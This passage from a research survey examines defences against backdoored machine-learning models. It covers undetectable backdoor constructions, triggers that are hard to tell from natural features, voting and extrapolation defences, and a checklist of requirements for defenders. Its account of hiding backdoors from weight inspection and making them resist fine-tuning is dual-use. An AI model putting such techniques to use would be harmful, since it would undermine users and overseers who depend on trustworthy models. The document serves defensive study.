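where $h$ is the original classifier. Producing a valid signature takes the attacker's private key. Without it, a defender cannot find even one input on which $h$ and $\tilde h$ differ, unless the signature scheme itself is broken. Seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help the defender make a new one.

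Someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, since this first construction makes no attempt to hide it. A second one hides the backdoor even from a defender who has all the weights and the clean training data. It applies to classifiers of the form

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

In honest training, the vectors $g_i$ and shifts $b_i$ are random, and the algorithm learns only the weights $w_i$. The attacker follows the algorithm exactly, on the right data, but replaces the random numbers with specially prepared ones. Adding a secret vector to the input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer. Telling the prepared numbers from random ones would require solving a problem whose difficulty modern cryptography relies on. A similar construction works for a simple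 network of another common type.

For these models, even the complete training set, guaranteed clean, is not enough to detect a backdoor, and that is the most demanding reference in this comparison. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer whose first layer stays random. They don't show that an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in a large language model, whose layers all change during training.

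Clean samples may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. A downloader who tried to fine-tune this network would notice that the training had no effect, so the method is better suited to models that people use without fine-tuning.

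One defence works without detection if the trigger is small. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers, so that two similar inputs get nearly the same result. The method needs no labels. But the defender has to know how much a trigger may change the input, and an attacker who learns the noise level can choose a larger change. More noise also makes the model less accurate.

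### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

A trainer with the whole dataset faces a different difficulty, since poisoned examples can look the same as clean ones. Suppose 200 reviews in the dataset mention a particular director and all are negative. Critics may dislike the director, or an attacker may have written the reviews. The text and labels could be identical in both cases, and a model would learn the same rule from them. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the clean data is structured.

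*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches and other patterns that act like triggers in public image classifiers trained without any poison. One of these patterns covered 6% of the image. A defence that searches for such patterns may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted. The weakness is still worth repairing for a user worried about misclassification, but it is poor evidence against the person who uploaded the model.

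Every detector has to add an assumption about how poisoned data differs from clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and they build a detector whose guarantee depends on this. As Esfandiari and colleagues point out, the guaranteed version has to solve a problem that can take exponential time, so in practice defenders would use an approximation without the guarantee. An attacker could also break the assumption by choosing a weaker trigger.

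### Checking one input without trusted labels

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than a verdict on the whole model. Their defender receives one input and has to decide whether it activates a backdoor. The defender can read the weights and draw any number of ordinary inputs, but the only labels come from the suspect model. This is the first meaning of "same distribution", and the problem takes the form of a game:

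1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of ordinary inputs and a clean function $f$ from a known class of functions.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender gets either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

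Without the second step, the defender could not win, because an attacker who picked the trigger could make the clean and backdoored functions interchangeable. The defender would then have no way to distinguish them from the model or the input.

The defence trains a new function on about $m = 1/(5\varepsilon)$ ordinary inputs, labelled by the suspect model, and uses it to predict the answer for the input being checked. It repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions disagree with the suspect model. The backdoor affects so few inputs that at least four out of five samples should contain none of them, and a function trained on such a sample cannot learn the attacker's answer.

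How well this works depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide points on a page into two groups, $d$ is 3. With enough votes, the defender's chance of being wrong is at most about

$$\frac{3d}{m} \approx 15\, d\, \varepsilon .$$

If the VC dimension $d$ is 10 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, each vote needs about 20,000 inputs and the defender errs at most 0.15% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the limit on the error rate rises to 15%. With a VC dimension of a million, a backdoor that changes one answer in 100,000 is far too frequent for the guarantee to apply. Large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the theorem offers them little protection unless the backdoor changes extraordinarily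 few answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that no other strategy can do better by more than a constant factor.

Computing time is another limit, because the best general strategy takes exponential time. A fast strategy exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples, but not for all programs of moderate size. The proof relies on a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions was scrambled. There is probably no fast strategy for networks large enough to imitate such programs either.

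Decision trees are a more encouraging case because the defender needs no samples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and the path of results leads to a leaf, which gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a given path of 20 tests is taken about once in a million times, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1% of inputs down paths that long. A backdoor that changes very few outputs needs a long path in either the clean tree or the altered one. Because the trigger was chosen at random, its path in the clean tree is probably short, so its path in the altered tree is probably long. The defender can therefore run the altered tree once on each input and reject any input that takes an unusually long path.

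The random trigger is the hardest assumption for a downloader to accept. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input chosen at random, whereas a real attacker picks a strange phrase or patch because it is rare. The result fits an attacker who must change the outcome for a particular person's application, whatever it contains, better than one who makes up a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

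*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) assumes almost the reverse. The attacker chooses the model and the input, but not the distribution or the correct answers, which is much closer to a download from a hub. The paper compares its approach to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

The simplest case is a model that should predict a number, such as a price, from $n$ measurements, where the correct answer is close to a linear function. To get a safe answer for an input $x^*$, the defender never uses the model's own answer for it. Instead, the defender draws two random inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, at distances $t_1$ and $t_2$ on the same side, and extrapolates:

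$$\hat y = \frac{t_2\,\tilde f(x_1) - t_1\,\tilde f(x_2)}{t_2 - t_1},$$

where $\tilde f$ is the suspect model. If the model answers 110 at distance 1 and 120 at distance 2, the estimate for $x^*$ is 100. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median.

The method chooses the pairs so that each point, taken alone, is an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on most ordinary inputs is therefore probably accurate on both points, even if the attacker has corrupted $x^*$ and everything near it. Adding noise to $x^*$ doesn't give this protection, because all the noisy copies stay in the corrupted area.

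Goldwasser and colleagues prove four results of this kind. The last column shows how much larger the error can be after the defence than in the suspect model's ordinary answers.

| Correct answers are close to | Trusted labels used by the method | What the defender gets | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs, such as a shallow decision tree | Yes | A complete clean model | Constant factor |
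| A linear function | None | One answer at a time | About $20n$ |
| A linear function with harmless random noise | Yes | One answer at a time, with no systematic bias | About $n^{0.9}$ |
| A polynomial of degree $d$ | None | One answer at a time | On the order of $(nd^2)^d$ |

The first result concerns Fourier-heavy functions. Any function of yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of simple patterns, and in a Fourier-heavy function every pattern that matters has a fairly large weight, so a backdoor that affects few inputs cannot hide these patterns. The defender uses the suspect model to find the patterns that matter, then discards its weights for them and estimates new ones from examples with trusted labels. The attacker has no influence on the final model, and for some functions this takes far less computation than learning from scratch is believed to need.

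Even the methods that don't use labels depend on the suspect model being accurate on ordinary inputs. The defender can check this with on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0^2$ trusted examples, where $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest acceptable error rate. An error rate of 5% requires a few hundred examples. A downloader would therefore want some labelled samples in every case.

The required accuracy is also high. With 100 measurements, a linear model has to be within 0.005 of the right price on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 10 of it. For a polynomial of degree 2, the guaranteed error is already on the order of 160,000 times the model's error. All four results assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known set, which is untrue of photographs and film reviews. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no secure method of this kind can work for every distribution. They present the work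 as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models.

### A proof of detection for someone with clean data

Esfandiari and colleagues' 2025 result comes closest to a practical test with a guarantee. It is meant for someone who has a clean labelled dataset and wants to check whether a later version contains poison. In their example, an attacker adds a small coloured square to some pictures so that a model mistakes military jets for airliners.

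The test trains one model on each dataset and asks which labels are plausible for a given picture. For dataset $D$, the plausibility $p^D(x,y)$ of label $y$ is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than $x$ fits $y$. The test then looks for a label that both datasets support:

$$p_\cap(x) = \max_y\ \min\big(p^{\text{clean}}(x,y),\ p^{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\big).$$

It flags the picture if $p_\cap(x)$ is at most a threshold such as 0.05. For a jet with the coloured square, the clean dataset supports only "military jet" and the poisoned one only "airliner", so the two datasets share no plausible label.

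The proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but much of it follows from the definition of an effective attack. That definition requires the attacker's label to be implausible before poisoning and the only plausible label afterwards, so it excludes a trigger that leaves two labels plausible. For two independent clean datasets, the chance of a flag is at most $1-(1-0.05)^2$, or 9.75%. Esfandiari and colleagues treat this as a limit on missed poisoning, although a calculation for clean data reads more naturally as a limit on false alarms.

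The measured results were better than that. At a 1% poisoning rate, the test missed 1.4% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures and flagged 1.6% of clean ones. For traffic signs, it missed 1.7% and flagged no clean pictures. But with a weak dose of poison on CIFAR-10, where the trigger worked 69% of the time, it missed 48% of triggered pictures. Against another attack, which slightly alters training pictures so that the model mislabels one chosen picture, it missed 9% of cases and flagged 3% of clean pictures.

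A downloader has neither of the two datasets. Someone with many trusted examples could train a second model to compare with the suspect one, but would then have a clean model and less reason to use the download. Esfandiari and colleagues leave open how little clean data would be enough and whether some attacks could be detected without any.

### When the samples do not match

A downloader's samples will rarely match the model's future inputs exactly. For test results, the cost of a mismatch is easy to calculate. Let $v$ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Then

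$$q_{\text{use}} \le q_{\text{sample}} + v .$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a mismatch of 5% raises the limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 5.3%. Running more tests on the same mismatched samples would hardly lower that limit. If the defender knows instead that no kind of input is more than $c$ times as common in use as in the sample, the limit is $c \cdot q_{\text{sample}}$, or 0.6% for $c = 2$. No such $c$ exists for a trigger that never appears in the sample.

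The effect on a repair is harder to predict. The classifier repairs described earlier took their clean sets from the same benchmark as the training data, so their success rates are weak evidence of how a repair would perform with a poorer match. Qwen2.5-Omni, the audio model whose backdoor reacted to one person's voice, provides better evidence. Clean recordings removed the backdoor for both speakers only when they included the target's own voice. The samples that worked best resembled the triggered inputs rather than the inputs most users would supply. A perfect match with ordinary use may therefore matter less to a repair than a few correctly labelled examples close to the trigger, and the downloader cannot plan for those.

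If the samples are unlabelled, the defender has only the suspect model's own answers to use as labels. The defender can train a fresh model to copy those answers, as Christiano and colleagues' voting defence does. If the samples never contain the trigger, they give the copy no direct example of the hidden behaviour. The copy still learns the suspect model's ordinary mistakes and any planted behaviour that needs no trigger. The hidden behaviour might also spread without the trigger, because in Phantom Transfer models picked up a preference from answers that never mentioned it. However, the model that wrote those answers was instructed to hold the preference throughout, so it is unclear whether a dormant backdoor would spread in the same way.

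Generic prompts can also be enough for a limited purpose, such as training an anchor model to expose differences. For this, the prompts only need to cover ordinary behaviour broadly, whereas a repair must also change the hidden behaviour.

### A specification that a defender can check

Anyone who claims that a defence needs only "same-distribution samples" should first name the triggers it covers, because the samples do not contain that information. They should then set six requirements for the samples, each with a test or record that another person can check.

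1. **Independence from the attacker.** Nobody who could have poisoned the model may have chosen, edited or labelled the samples. No statistical test can confirm this, so the defender should record who produced each sample, where and when. Reviews written by the downloader's colleagues pass. New reviews from the website that supplied the training data do not.

2. **A contamination bound.** The defence should state how many poisoned examples in a set of a given size it has withstood in tests. The defender can estimate the actual rate by inspecting $m$ random samples. If the inspector recognises a poisoned example with probability $s$ and finds none, the contamination rate is below about $3/(sm)$ with 95% confidence. In the human study on CIFAR-10, $s$ was about 0.89 when the attacker had changed both pictures and labels, but at most 0.14 when only the pictures had changed. Inspecting 1,000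 examples would give limits of 0.34% and at least 2.1%. The second is too high for I-BAU.

3. **Labels.** The specification should say whether the defence needs no labels, the suspect model's labels or trusted ones, and how many wrong labels it tolerates. Two people can label the same 200 reviews independently to estimate how often they disagree. Labels from another model count as trusted only if the defender also has a reason to trust that model.

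4. **Sample size.** The defence should report results for several sizes, including the smallest at which it still works. Testing the finished model needs a separate set. To show that a particular failure occurs in fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs takes about 300 tests without one, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

5. **Tolerated mismatch.** The defender can train a classifier to tell the samples from real inputs and test it on equal numbers of new examples of each. The best possible accuracy is $(1+v)/2$, so an accuracy of 60% points to a mismatch $v$ of at least 20%. A result near 50% is only weak reassurance, because a better classifier might find a difference. The developers of a defence should measure attack success and clean accuracy at several levels of mismatch, for example with reviews of films, then books, then restaurants.

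6. **Further fine-tuning.** A test result lapses when anyone adapts the model, and the next developer usually needs new samples to repeat the test. If someone turns the film-review classifier into a filter for customer complaints, the ordinary inputs are now complaints, and the old reviews no longer come from the same distribution. To claim that a repair lasts, a defence's developers should fine-tune the repaired model on several new tasks and measure the attack success rate again after each one.
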